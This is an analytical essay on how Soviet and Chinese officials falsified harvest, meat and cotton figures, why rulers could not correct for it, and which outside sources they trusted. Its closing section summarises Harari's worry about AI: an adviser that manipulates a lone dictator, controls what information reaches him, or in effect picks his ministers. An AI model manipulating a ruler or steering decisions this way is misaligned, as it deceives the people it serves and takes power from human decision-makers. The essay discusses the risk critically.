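A June 1986 resolution of the Uzbek party and government, quoted in *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla 2017), put the cotton that never existed at 4.548 million tonnes for 1978–83. That averaged about 758,000 tonnes a year, or 13 per cent of the target. The farms received 2.866 billion rubles for this cotton, of which 1.178 billion supposedly went on wages.

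Other estimates range from 270,000 tonnes a year to more than a million. Some of the gap may come from different units, since raw cotton weighs about three times as much as its fibre and authors do not always say which they mean. The 1986 resolution was also a political document that blamed Rashidov personally, so its precise totals deserve some caution.

Uzbek officials overstated how much cotton they had planted, harvested and sold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told*. They also diverted money meant for new fields, irrigation and warehouses. The Ryazan campaign had left farms in debt, but in Uzbekistan the state's payments for cotton that did not exist produced a large cash surplus. Wages for people who had picked nothing could pay for bribes. Local officials bribed their superiors, and the money also reached Moscow.

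The most prominent recipient was Yuri Churbanov, the first deputy minister of the interior and Brezhnev's son-in-law. Prosecutors said he had protected the Uzbek officials from police investigation for almost a decade. They charged him with taking bribes equivalent to 1.1 million dollars.

### Did satellites expose the fraud?

In a popular version of the story, satellite photographs showed empty desert where Uzbek officials had reported cotton. *Cotton in Uzbekistan*, on the website Facts and Details, repeats this as fact and attributes the photographs to spy satellites. An early version appears in *Soviet ‘Cotton Mafia’ in Spotlight*, a Los Angeles Times report on the opening of Churbanov's trial in 1988. In this account, Yuri Andropov, a former KGB chief who succeeded Brezhnev as Soviet leader in November 1982, examined the photographs himself. He then summoned Rashidov to Moscow, received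 no explanation and ordered the KGB to investigate. The newspaper attributes the meeting to unnamed Soviet sources and cites no document for the photographs.

The claim is technically plausible. In the mid-1970s Uzbekistan had more than 20,000 square kilometres under cotton. If all the missing cotton had been attributed to invented fields with the same yields as real ones, those fields would have covered nearly 3,000 square kilometres, enough for their absence to show up in a photograph. But officials could also pad a harvest by adding tonnes to the receipts for a real field, which a photograph would not reveal.

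According to the same newspaper report, Andropov had also noticed that reported cotton harvests kept rising while the output of cotton cloth did not.

Cucciolla's account of the inquiry begins with prosecutors and KGB officers sent from Moscow in 1983 and does not mention satellites. According to the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (2017), the corruption was exposed by that year's "Bukhara affair", in which investigators caught regional police and trade officials taking bribes. Rashidov found out who had alerted Moscow and had the leaders of the republic's KGB removed, according to *Up Against the “Mafia”*, a Soviet-era account of the case. This left the investigator Telman Gdlyan and his team largely isolated. There is no good evidence that satellite photographs exposed the fraud, though Andropov may have seen some as well.

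### Purge, trials and the Uzbek objections

Rashidov died suddenly in 1983, and Andropov died in February 1984. The campaign continued under their successors. By January 1985 the party had removed 40 of Uzbekistan's 65 provincial party secretaries, including 10 of the 13 provincial first secretaries, and 260 city and district secretaries. Moscow then sent several hundred mostly Russian officials to run the republic. Cucciolla counts 58,000 officials caught up in the affair, 20,000 of whom faced criminal charges. In 1988 a court sentenced Churbanov to twelve years in prison.

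Gdlyan and his colleague Nikolai Ivanov became celebrities and went into politics. From 1989 the Uzbek press accused them of extorting confessions, including by torture. Uzbek politicians had reason to discredit them, but Viktor Ilyukhin, a Soviet prosecutor, also accused their team of grossly illegal methods. In September 1989 the Uzbek government set up a commission to review the cases. In February 1991 the republic's supreme court acquitted or cleared 1,600 people as wrongly convicted and awarded them more than 1.5 million rubles in compensation.

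Uzbek leaders also objected that Moscow had made the republic a scapegoat. Islam Karimov, who became Uzbekistan's leader in 1989 and later its first president, said that Moscow had imposed cotton on the republic and replaced anyone who refused. He asked why Rashidov was the only one of Brezhnev's associates people remembered. The party head of Tashkent province went further in December 1990, calling the purge "a small genocide" and comparing it to Stalin's terror of 1937.

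The complaint that Uzbeks were scapegoated has some support. Pasilov's *"Cotton case" in Uzbekistan* argues from Uzbek archives that false reporting was typical of the Soviet planned economy. The cases in Ryazan and in Soviet industry confirm this. Brown's *Qoralash* examines how the Soviet press turned the scandal into a story about Uzbek backwardness. Cucciolla points out that many of the officials involved were not Uzbeks and that only part of the corruption concerned cotton.

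None of this means that the missing cotton existed. Karimov conceded that some of the convictions were justified. He also had a political reason to forgive, because he needed the support of officials who had risen under Rashidov. Shortly before the December 1991 presidential election, he put into effect an amnesty for people convicted in the cotton cases. His government later named streets after Rashidov and opened a museum in his honour in Jizzakh, Rashidov's native city.

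## Why officials lied and why rulers could not correct for it

The officials who falsified meat figures in Ryazan had different reasons from those who falsified rice figures in Huanjiang, and different people exposed them. The table compares five cases.

| Case | Who lied | What they feared or gained | What could expose them | How the lie ended | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet harvests and census, 1932–39 | Stalin and the Politburo chose totals; statisticians supplied the figures | Statisticians feared arrest or execution; leaders wanted proof of success | Collective farms' own reports; the 1937 count | Statisticians revised most of the harvests from 1956; historians found the census papers when the archives opened | Peasants, who gave up a larger share of the crop than the figures implied; statisticians |
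| Soviet factories, 1943–62 | Directors, with help from accountants, customers and local party secretaries | Loss of a bonus or a career | Customers short of goods; workers who knew | The factory caught up, or its debt grew until somebody complained | Customers, tenants of unfinished flats, some managers |
| Chinese harvests, 1958–60 | Officials from village to province | A rightist label, dismissal or a beating; promotion for a few | Falling grain stocks; letters; visitors | Mao received a frank report on Xinyang in October 1960 | Villagers, at least 16 million of whom died; honest officials |
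| Ryazan meat, 1959–60 | First secretary Larionov and his district secretaries | Disgrace in front of Khrushchev; national fame | Inspectors, statisticians, a letter from a procurement official | Too many leaks by the summer of 1960 | Collective farms, left with heavy debts and depleted herds |
| Uzbek cotton, 1978–83 | The republic's leaders and officials below them | Standing in Moscow; cash | Mills whose output of cloth did not rise | Investigators from Moscow arrived in 1983 | The state budget; innocent people whom the investigators accused |

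### Fear, rivalry, money and protection

Terror influenced reporting most in China after the Lushan meeting of 1959 and among Soviet statisticians in the 1930s. But fear leads officials to falsify figures only when they are more afraid of reporting the truth than of being caught lying. Under Stalin, the courts also punished false reports from factories. In an earlier interview that Harrison quotes, a former Soviet ministry official said that "a serious person does not falsify report data", because everyone was checking all the time.

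Rivalry affected the size of the lies. A Soviet director was judged mainly against his own target, so he had little reason to claim much more than 100 per cent. Chinese communes, however, competed with one another to report record harvests, and each new claim had to exceed the last. Some Chinese provinces ended up claiming three or four times their real harvest.

Money was a motive for lying in Soviet factories and a stronger one in Uzbekistan, where payments for cotton that did not exist financed bribes. It was a much weaker motive in China, where a village that claimed a record harvest owed the state more grain.

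Officials in Ryazan also protected one another. Historians usually attribute the fraud there to Khrushchev and Larionov's power over servile officials or to the utopian mood of the time, but Gorlizki finds both explanations insufficient. Fear was present, and an anonymous letter writer said that an official who objected to the meat pledge might as well have signed his own resignation. But Larionov also looked after the people who lied for him. Nikolai Kabanov, whose district had the most sales that existed only on paper, became a Hero of Socialist Labour in December 1959 and was invited to that month's Central Committee meeting.

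Chinese officials had much less of this protection. At the Xinyang forecast meetings, each county secretary kept quiet because he could not count on the others. The two arrangements produced similar falsehoods, but an outsider could expose Ryazan's fraud by finding one frightened participant, whereas in Xinyang the participants who spoke up lost their posts and the false figures went uncorrected.

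The rulers were deceived to different degrees. Stalin invented the population figure himself, though he probably thought the harvests of 1931 and 1932 were larger than they were. Mao believed the 1958 harvest was large but did not believe the highest claims. Khrushchev seems to have believed the reported meat figures until 1960.

### Prendergast's yes men

An official may distort a report even when he faces no danger. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, models a worker and a supervisor in an ordinary firm. The supervisor wants to know some quantity, such as the best setting for a machine. The worker can estimate it by working hard, and the supervisor has a rougher estimate of his own. Nobody will ever learn the true answer, so the supervisor can judge the worker only by comparing the two estimates. This gives the worker a reason to work hard, since a careful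 estimate will usually be close to the supervisor's, but also a reason to find out what the supervisor thinks and move his report towards it.

Suppose a county official inspects the fields and expects a harvest of 10,000 tonnes. He has heard that the prefecture expects 20,000, so he reports 15,000. Even if his superior knows that officials shade their reports this way, he cannot tell whether this official expected 10,000 and heard 20,000, or expected 15,000 and heard 15,000. The superior can correct for shading on average, but he cannot recover what the official knew about this particular county.

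Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better with weaker incentive pay, because workers who gain less by agreeing with their manager have more reason to be honest. He also expects decisions to be more centralised, since reports from below are less useful.

Prendergast's model fits part of what happened in China. Officials in Hunan kept submitting new harvest figures until their superiors stopped sending them back, and the superiors had no better way to measure the harvest. But in the model, the superior wants the truth and makes a sensible allowance for flattery. Fan and colleagues find that Mao did not allow for it enough, probably because he wanted to believe the reports. They add that he thought some competition over records was good for national morale, so he had a reason to tolerate exaggeration even when he recognised it.

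The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the model, a supervisor should hide his opinion until he has the report, but real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions known. Hanson suggests that they do this because they have bosses of their own, to whom a manager looks incompetent if his subordinates disagree with him. Such a manager makes sure that his subordinates agree while appearing to welcome dissent. This fits the behavior of Lu Xianwen, the first secretary of Xinyang. When the province queried his figures, he called the county secretaries back and let them know that somebody had doubted the original forecasts.

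Prendergast's model does not fit the Soviet factories well. A director had a written target, and his superiors could in principle count the tanks. He lied because he had missed the target and expected nobody to count them. The model does not fit the 1937 census either, because the enumerators reported a number that Stalin did not want, and he suppressed it.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the model by showing that a well-designed contract can give the worker reason both to work hard and to report truthfully, so a firm need not choose between them. Their result matters less for Mao's China, where officials could not have relied on such a contract because no court could have enforced it against Mao.

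### The dictator's dilemma as a gamble

Prendergast's worker risks only his pay, whereas in the dictator's dilemma the ruler's threats make people afraid to tell him the truth. Wintrobe illustrates this with the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they could out of fear, and Nero decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. Khrushchev made a similar mistake when he chose Ryazan as a model province partly because of milk yields that its officials had inflated.

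Gehlbach and colleagues model the dilemma formally. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public sign, such as the mood of a crowd. In the model, crowds always cheer a popular ruler, but they sometimes cheer an unpopular one too, and do so more often as the regime becomes more repressive.

Suppose a ruler believes he has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and that crowds always cheer a popular ruler. If one crowd in ten would also cheer an unpopular ruler, then cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 87 per cent. If eight in ten would, it rises only to 45 per cent. If all of them would, he learns nothing from the cheering and the chance stays at 40 per cent.

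The ruler must then decide whether to call out his security forces, which is easier in a more repressive state. In a mild regime, he and the opposition both believe the cheers, so he faces no dilemma. In a very harsh one, he calls out the forces anyway. In a regime between these extremes, a ruler who was not very likely to be popular to begin with gambles that the cheers are genuine and sometimes loses power.

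All 22 of the provinces that Fan and colleagues list exaggerated their harvests in 1958, so Beijing could hardly tell from a report of a bumper crop whether a province had one. The problem grew worse after Lushan. Fan and colleagues note that some local officials admitted modest falls in output in 1960, but none voluntarily reported the mass starvation. Beijing responded to the little bad news that officials dared to send by cutting procurement slightly, and it sent no relief.

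The dilemma explains less about the Soviet cases after Stalin. Kirov's first secretary was as much of a bully as Larionov, yet thousands of complaints about his province reached Moscow. Fear of a superior keeps people quiet only if no one above him will listen. In 1959, a county secretary in Henan who wanted to go over his superiors' heads could appeal only to the leaders who had just purged Peng Dehuai.

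### Loyal ministers and able ones

A ruler also chooses who reports to him. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that dictators often surround themselves with mediocre people because an able minister is better at judging when to betray the ruler.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot against the ruler has a 30 per cent chance of being strong enough to succeed. An able minister can tell a strong plot from a weak one, so he joins only the strong ones and betrays the ruler three times in ten. A dull minister knows only the odds. If he would lose as much from a failed plot as he would gain from a successful one, he always stays loyal. Now suppose that only one plot in a hundred is strong. The able minister will hardly ever betray the ruler, and his good advice is worth the risk. Secure rulers can therefore appoint able ministers,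 while insecure rulers choose loyal ones and get worse advice.

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin later added a feedback effect. In this account, repression protects the ruler for the moment but makes losing power worse for him, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes worse decisions. They cite the Great Leap as a case in which subordinates knew better than the leader but could not stop him.

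Several of Mao's personnel decisions fit the model. He promoted Ke Qingshi and Li Jingquan for their enthusiasm, and removed Peng Dehuai, whom he accused of leading a faction. The anti-rightist campaign of 1957–58 also drove out trained statisticians. But Mao's position was strong in 1958. Fan and colleagues describe his authority in the party as unchallenged since the early 1950s, although other party leaders had blocked his economic plans in 1956. The model describes insecure rulers, so it applies to Mao only if he felt far less secure than he was.

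Mao also kept some able men in office but lost the use of their knowledge. Zhou Enlai, who had been right about the economy in 1956, remained premier after three humiliating self-criticisms. Xue Muqiao, the head of the statistics bureau, understood the false figures well enough to advise his staff to keep the real ones. Larionov's district secretaries, by contrast, used their loyalty and skill to keep the meat fraud going.

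### Why discounting did not work

A ruler who knew that officials exaggerated could correct for it fairly well by scaling their reports down, if they all exaggerated by the same proportion. The following illustration shows what happens when they do not. Two provinces each grow 10 units of grain, but one exaggerates as little as Jilin did in 1958 and the other as much as Shandong did. The ruler is assumed to know the exact average exaggeration, so he divides both reports by about 2.6 and takes grain equal to a third of each corrected figure.

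| Units of grain | Cautious province | Boastful province |
|---|---|---|
| Real crop | 10 | 10 |
| Overstated by | 13.4% | 307.8% |
| Reported crop | 11.34 | 40.78 |
| Crop after the ruler's discount | 4.35 | 15.65 |
| Levy of one third | 1.45 | 5.22 |
| Left in the province | 8.55 | 4.78 |

The ruler estimates the national total correctly, at 20 units, and collects a third of it. But he takes 52 per cent of the boastful province's crop and less than 15 per cent of the other's. Discounting still helps, because without it the boastful province would owe 13.6 units, more than it grew.

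The same calculation with the 22 provincial reports of 1958 gives a similar result. Together they put the crop at about 2.2 times its real size. If Beijing had divided every report by 2.2 and taken a third of the corrected figure, it would have claimed about 60 per cent of Shandong's real harvest.

The Soviet yields for 1933 would have been easier to correct than figures that thousands of frightened people had inflated separately, because one commission had inflated all the Soviet yields by one method. The approved national yield was 34 per cent higher than the farms' own reports. Dividing by 1.34 would have brought four of the five main grain regions to within 10 per cent of those reports. Only the Lower Volga would have stayed far too high, and its figures are incomplete.

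Officials also react to a discount. The leaders of the cautious province would see Beijing count their crop as 4.35 units. They would owe less grain, but they would appear to have the worst harvest in the country while the party was punishing pessimists. The next year they would have good reason to claim more, so the average exaggeration would rise and the old discount would be too small.

To know how much to discount officials' reports, a ruler needs a measurement that does not come from those officials. If he had a reliable one for each province, he would not need to discount the reports at all. Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, had no independent measurement in November 1958, and his estimate of the crop was more than double the real figure even after he allowed for exaggeration.

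### Promises that nobody could enforce

Because false reports are so hard to correct, a ruler might try to get true ones by promising not to punish honest officials. Suppose an official thinks a false report has a one in ten chance of ruining him, and that being punished for honesty would be equally bad. He will tell the truth only if he thinks the ruler is at least 90 per cent likely to protect him. The real risk of lying was often much lower than one in ten. Party investigators in Moscow confirmed only 88 cases of Soviet padding in twenty years.

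Nobody can force a dictator to keep such a promise. The Independent Institute's review of Wintrobe's book contrasts this with democracies, where voters can remove a leader who breaks his word. In Wintrobe's account, dictators rely instead on networks of personal loyalty. Egorov and Sonin add that a ruler has little reason to give a reward once he has the service, and that he can't credibly promise a mild punishment to a plotter who fails. An official who brings bad news can't rely on a promise of leniency either if the ruler might take criticism for a plot, as Mao did with Peng's.

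The ruler's promise also has to protect an official from his immediate superior. Khrushchev's assurance that Ryazan could honestly admit a small shortfall did not protect Aleksei Evtyukhin, the procurement official who wrote to ask Khrushchev where the meat was, because Evtyukhin's own district secretary organised the attack on him. Harrison found in the files of the party's control commission that it apologised in 1961 for failing to tell the Central Committee about warnings it had received of padded farm figures.

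Stalin had tried threats instead of promises. A June 1947 law on the theft of state property made it a crime to know of other people's thefts and not report them. Harrison cites the historian James Heinzen, who reads the law as an official admission that people did not want to inform. The law gave them a reason to speak but no protection from colleagues and managers, who could retaliate faster than Moscow could help.

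A ruler can make a promise believable by keeping it when that hurts him. Mao asked for honest figures in April 1959, and three months later Peng's criticism gave him a chance to show he meant it. To protect Peng, Mao would have had to accept criticism of his own policy in front of the men who had opposed it in 1956. The worse a policy goes, the more a ruler needs honest reports and the more he stands to lose by rewarding them. County secretaries who heard of Peng's fall had no reason to trust the next request for the truth.

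## Where rulers looked for more truthful sources

A ruler who knows that officials lie has good reason to look for more truthful sources. Soviet and Chinese leaders found ways to get information outside the ordinary chain of reports, but they ruined some of the people who brought them bad news and rewarded others. They also trusted scientists whose findings matched their hopes.

### Police, inspectors and letters

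Communist governments collected information mainly through the party, the secret police and the state news agency. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov spent fifteen years studying archives from Bulgaria to China to learn what these bodies told their leaders. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that such governments learned to solve the dictator's dilemma, which earlier theorists had thought unsolvable.

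Fear distorts some sources more than others. People pretend to be loyal when they suspect that the police are watching them, and they do the same in opinion polls. In CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), Dimitrov discusses a Bulgarian research centre whose polls showed 90 to 92 per cent agreement with official policy. A former employee told him that the staff had warned the leaders that the figures could not be true, and that the leaders already knew.

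Dimitrov considers citizens' complaints more reliable, because a person who asks for housing, a job or unpaid wages gains nothing by hiding the problem. Officials treated the number of complaints as a measure of trust. One Bulgarian administrator who received very few complaints concluded that either the government had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted it.

Complaints did not always reach the ruler. The post office in Xinyang confiscated letters about the famine, and officials in Moscow sent warnings about Ryazan's meat back to the people they accused. Secret police reports could also be blocked where a local leader controlled the police, as Larionov did in Ryazan. Police reports that did get through, such as those Stalin received on the famine of 1932–33, could describe hunger in a village but not measure the national harvest.

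Inspectors from the capital were harder for local officials to control, but they were slow. The inspectors Beijing sent to Xinyang in February 1960 took three months to count the dead. According to O'Neill, the party arrested one county chief there in September and criticised two others.

### Internal Reference

Beijing had a source of news besides its provincial officials, but it did not provide crop measurements. On 22 September 1949 the news agency Xinhua published the first issue of Internal Reference, a secret bulletin for members of the Central Committee and the provinces' top party committees. The journalists who wrote for it also wrote for the public press, and editors decided which stories were fit for ordinary readers.

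In *Eyes Only*, Dimitrov (2025) coded all 3,612 issues up to the end of 1964. He found reports of famine, shortages, corruption and unrest among minorities, but reports of hostile opinions about the party were the most frequent. In the same years, the People's Daily mainly printed praise for the party's achievements.

The party's rules for the bulletin date from July 1953. Schoenhals (1985), in *Elite Information in China*, explains that reporters had to report facts without adding opinions or demands. Mao encouraged them to expose officials who abused their power, and defended them when provincial leaders objected. But the rules also gave those leaders some protection. A reporter could send a story about a county or village committee straight to Xinhua's head office, but had to show a story about a provincial committee to that committee first. If the committee disagreed, Beijing received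 its objections along with the story. So a journalist who wanted to blame Henan's leaders for the famine would have had to show them the accusation first.

The propaganda department had its own secret bulletin. A historian who read its 1954–1966 issues describes them in an interview, *China's Beijing whistleblowers' secret reports and the consequences of censorship* (2023). In late 1958 the bulletin carried the first warning of mass deaths to the leaders, when it reported deaths in Yunnan that alarmed Mao. Mao later let the campaign continue, and the historian found no further reports of starvation. An editor who put a letter about the catastrophe into an internal journal in 1959 spent ten years in a labour camp.

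The English text of the interview is a rough translation, so its details may be unreliable. But the silence it describes fits that of the Xinhua reporter who saw corpses beside the road in Xinyang and did not dare to write about them. It is also compatible with Dimitrov's count, which covers fifteen years, since journalists could have reported hunger in most of those years and kept quiet in the worst ones.

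Mao had by then begun to doubt Internal Reference for another reason. In February 1959 he told provincial and city secretaries that its reports of unrest at Beijing University in 1957 had exaggerated the danger and frightened him. He suggested that the party had launched the first anti-rightist campaign partly because of this mistake. If he was right, a channel designed to bypass frightened officials had helped to cause much of their fear.

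In 1962 Mao rebuked Xinhua again, this time for printing too many favourable reports on experiments that gave peasants more responsibility for their own output. Schoenhals suggests, on what he admits is scant evidence, that Mao feared the reports would win over his colleagues, which would have been a reason to stop them even if he believed they were accurate.

Dimitrov argues that communist leaders pay attention to their intelligence reports. He notes that top Chinese leaders wrote instructions on 1,460 of Xinhua's internal reports in 2005 and on 4,557 in 2011. These figures show that leaders read the reports and act on them, but they don't measure how much the writers leave out. Chinese academics have told him that internal reports can earn them bigger bonuses and faster promotion than journal articles do, which also gives them a reason to write what leaders will like.

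### Qian Xuesen and the sunlight

Mao gave particular weight to the views of Qian Xuesen, who had no harvest of his own to report. Qian was China's best-known scientist, a rocket specialist whom the United States had deported in 1955. In June 1958, a few days after Suiping's first record claims, he published an article calculating from the energy in sunlight that a mu of land could yield more than twenty times the 2,000-odd jin of grain that Suiping was claiming.

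Another article, in the magazine Knowledge is Power, set out the calculation in more detail, and Wu Xiaobo reproduces it. Qian began with the carbohydrate that plants on one mu could make if they used all the energy in a year's sunlight, and then made four deductions. The table repeats his calculation with two modern figures for the share of sunlight that plants can use. The first, 4.6 per cent, is roughly the theoretical limit for rice and wheat. The second, 2.4 per cent, is about what the best fields of such crops achieve.

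| Step (jin per mu) | Qian's figures | With 4.6% | With 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants use all the sunlight | 940,000 | 940,000 | 940,000 |
| Leaves use only part of it (Qian: one sixth) | 156,000 | 43,200 | 22,600 |
| Half of the plant is grain | 78,000 | 21,600 | 11,300 |
| Cloud takes away a quarter | 58,500 | 16,200 | 8,500 |
| Crops grow for two thirds of the year | 39,000 | 10,800 | 5,600 |

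Qian's largest mistake was the one-sixth figure. Plants cannot use about half the energy in sunlight because of its wavelength, and they lose most of the rest making sugar and staying alive. Correcting the one-sixth alone makes his answer about seven times smaller.

Even so, 5,600 jin is too high, because he also overestimated two other figures. Growing 940,000 jin of carbohydrate on one mu would take about 11,000 megajoules of sunlight per square metre. Deducting a quarter for cloud leaves more than 8,000, but China's main rice regions receive only about 5,000 a year. A rice crop also stands in the field for about four months, not the eight he assumed. Correcting both figures lowers the result to roughly 1,700 jin. According to China Daily's *To grow is glorious* (2021), Chinese hybrid rice averaged 7.5 tonnes per hectare in 2017, or 1,000 jin per mu, nearly five times the average grain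 yield of 1958.

People also misused the article. Qian had estimated an upper limit, assuming farmers had enough water and fertiliser. Even a correct limit could not have shown whether a particular field in Henan had produced what its officials claimed.

On the night of 11 July 1959, three days before Peng Dehuai wrote his letter, Mao talked at Lushan with Zhou Xiaozhou and Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries. By Wu's account, Mao said that after the party congress of May 1958, Qian's article and a stream of good news, people had naturally begun to let their imaginations run wild. Wu's magazine essay gives no source for the remark, but Li Rui later wrote something similar. Iris Chang's biography of Qian, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), cites Li's book on Mao, in which Li wrote, without naming Qian, that Mao had believed a famous scientist's article and for a time worried about having too much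 food.

The party historian Luo Pinghan, quoted by Wu, thinks that Mao, a farmer's son, half doubted the records until Qian, a scientist, convinced him they were possible. The inflated reports began before Qian's article, and Tan Zhenlin's national estimate came from the provinces, so Qian did not cause the inflation. But his article removed a doubt that might have led Mao to check the reports.

Qian was less independent than he looked. In 1957 he had publicly denounced a fellow scientist, Qian Weichang, during the anti-rightist campaign, and in December 1958 he joined the party. Chang could not establish whether he wrote the article out of conviction, fear or ambition. The Beijing publisher of the Chinese translation of her book cut almost all of the chapter that discusses the article. The physicist Fang Lizhi later called the calculation completely wrong and lamented that nobody in China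 had had the authority and freedom to criticise it.

### Lysenko

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko kept the trust of two rulers for much longer. He came from a peasant family and promised larger harvests from cheap methods, such as soaking and chilling seed before sowing. He relied heavily on questionnaires sent to collective farms, whose managers had strong reasons to report success. Stalin called out "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko" at a farm congress in 1935, and in 1948 he edited the speech with which Lysenko drove genetics out of Soviet science. Nikolai Vavilov, the leading plant geneticist and a critic of Lysenko, had died in prison in 1943.

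Khrushchev denounced many of Stalin's crimes but protected Lysenko. He liked practical men who promised quick results on farms, as he showed again with Larionov. Lysenko lost his institute only in 1965, after Khrushchev's fall. An official inquiry that year discredited his claimed results with dairy cattle. Unlike Qian, who had made one influential mistake outside his own field, Lysenko had a career to protect and could rely on the state to silence scientists who tested his claims.

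### Bodyguards and jeeps

After the news from Xinyang, Mao also sent bodyguards to their home villages to report on conditions. A soldier visiting his parents attracted less attention than an official delegation, his relatives had reason to trust him, and no county secretary could edit his report. The guards could tell Mao whether people in a particular village were starving, though they could not measure a harvest and might still have softened bad news for him.

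In March 1961 the leaders decided to investigate the countryside before settling on a new farm policy, and Liu Shaoqi went to his native Hunan. According to Dikötter, quoted in *Glimpses of the early 1960s’ cultural revival in response to desperation* (Jones, 2019), Liu left the provincial capital on 2 April with only two jeeps, to avoid the bodyguards and local officials who usually accompanied a visiting leader.

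Even then, villagers were slow to tell Liu what they thought of the communal canteens in the first brigade he stayed with, which the province had held up as a model. In his home village he apologised for the people's hardship, and they closed their canteen. Other leaders' aides found similar discontent. Hu Qiaomu, Mao's former ghost-writer, wrote field reports on the canteens, which the party leadership circulated with Mao's comments on 26 April in the CCP Central Committee's *Transmitted by the CCP CC* (1961).

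By the middle of 1961 the leaders had let villages give up the canteens and decided to send some 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside. Liu's visit was only one reason, because Beijing had begun relief and grain imports before he set out. The visit also changed what he was willing to say, and in January 1962 he told the conference of 7,000 officials that the disaster was 30 per cent natural and 70 per cent man-made, a formula he had heard from Hunan peasants.

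Such visits led Liu to warn officials in 1964 not to believe the province, the prefecture or the county. Even the commune did not know the true situation, he said, and the village party branch knew it but would not tell. "What you hear will be fabrications," he told them, as quoted in *Information, Decision-Making and China's "Great Cultural Revolution"* (Schoenhals, 2006).

### Soldiers, dancers and a schoolteacher

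Mao shared this distrust, but extended it to Liu. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the party, and Liu was its most prominent victim. That October, Mao complained that Deng Xiaoping, then the party's general secretary, kept things from him. Within four months he accused the group that had replaced Deng's office of the same thing. He exempted only Zhou Enlai, whom he also suspected by 1973.

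He also replaced his reporters. From September 1966 to May 1969 a new Journalist's Station sent at least 200 people around the country. Most were army officers without journalistic training, whom the leadership had chosen for their politics. They telephoned their news to Beijing, which sometimes issued a bulletin every hour. One recalled that they feared making mistakes and knew little about what was happening locally. Schoenhals adds that they were very eager to please their superiors.

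Some sources took risks to report the truth. In February 1967 the army in Inner Mongolia jailed and beat two of them for reporting that soldiers had fired on crowds. Zhou Enlai secured their release, and in May the leadership purged the region's commanders. That year, soldiers in Qinghai province killed 169 civilians who had occupied a newspaper office. Their deputy commander told Beijing that the occupiers had rifles. A survivor's letter led Mao to order an investigation, which found that they had none.

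In both cases the witnesses accused officers whom Mao did not need to defend. When Jiang Qing, Mao's wife, planned to read the protest posters at Shanghai's police headquarters in July 1966, the police chiefs had officers work through the night to remove awkward posters and write new ones that directed criticism away from the chiefs.

Mao sometimes used one source to check another. On 18 August 1967, soon after he had ordered the army to arm civilian radicals, General Xu Shiyou talked with him for three hours and apparently told him that the army was unhappy with the course of the Cultural Revolution. Mao then sent for two young women he knew well, members of a Zhejiang folk dance troupe who had written to him about the chaos in their province. They told him what they had seen, acting out how crowds abused their victims, and he thanked them for letting him hear the truth. By 25 August he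 was restricting the arming of radicals, and by late September he had abandoned it.

Schoenhals thinks the dancers' account helped Mao accept what he was hearing from other sources. The policy was also causing deadly fighting and unrest in the army, so he might have dropped it anyway. Mao could not have known how typical the women's experience was, but they commanded no troops, held no office, and were describing events they had witnessed.

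Some years later a schoolteacher in rural Fujian wrote to Mao about the desperate situation of his son, whom the state had sent to a remote mountain village after junior middle school under a policy of moving educated young people out of the cities. Mao's official biographers say that he wept over the letter, and Mao said he had kept it for months and read it three times. In April 1973 he sent the teacher 300 yuan and called for a general solution. A government conference followed, and conditions for the young people improved.

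Like Peng Dehuai, the teacher had described the harm one of Mao's policies was doing in a private letter. Peng was a marshal with allies in the leadership, and Mao treated his letter as the work of a faction, but a village schoolteacher could not have led one.

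## Why an AI adviser might appeal to a misinformed ruler

An AI system can seem even more of an outsider than the schoolteacher who wrote to Mao. It does not hope for promotion or fear arrest, and it has no allies in the leadership. A ruler who has learned that officials lie might therefore trust it more than them.

### Harari's argument

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari raises a related worry in *Nexus* (2024), a history of how information has held societies together. He calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

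In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, Harari points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An autocrat therefore has good reason to distrust the people closest to him.

Harari gives two reasons why a misinformed ruler might come to rely on AI. A dictatorship sends its information to one centre, and officials at the centre of the Soviet Union could not process it all. An AI system improves with more data, so a ruler might expect it to finally make central control work. A regime that treats its leader as infallible may also come to treat its AI that way.

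The Soviet and Chinese cases suggest that a misinformed ruler might value an AI adviser more for its apparent lack of any motive to deceive him than for its speed. Planners in Beijing in 1958 could add up the provincial reports, but the reports were false, and processing them faster would not have corrected them.

In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, Harari says that an AI able to manipulate an American president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". *Nexus* gives the Roman emperor Tiberius as a precedent. Sejanus, the commander of his guard, encouraged him to withdraw to Capri and then controlled the information that reached him.

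Trofim Lysenko is a closer precedent, since he needed to convince only Stalin and then Khrushchev, not the geneticists.

The people who train an AI adviser, write its instructions or choose its data could use it to steer a ruler, as Sejanus steered Tiberius. The system itself could also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Harari is mainly concerned with misalignment. In one invented scene in *Nexus*, a security algorithm wakes a dictator at four in the morning to report that his defence minister is about to have him killed, and recommends a drone strike on the minister. The dictator has no time to check the report. He will be killed if he ignores it and it is true, but if he believes it, the algorithm in effect decides who stays in his government.

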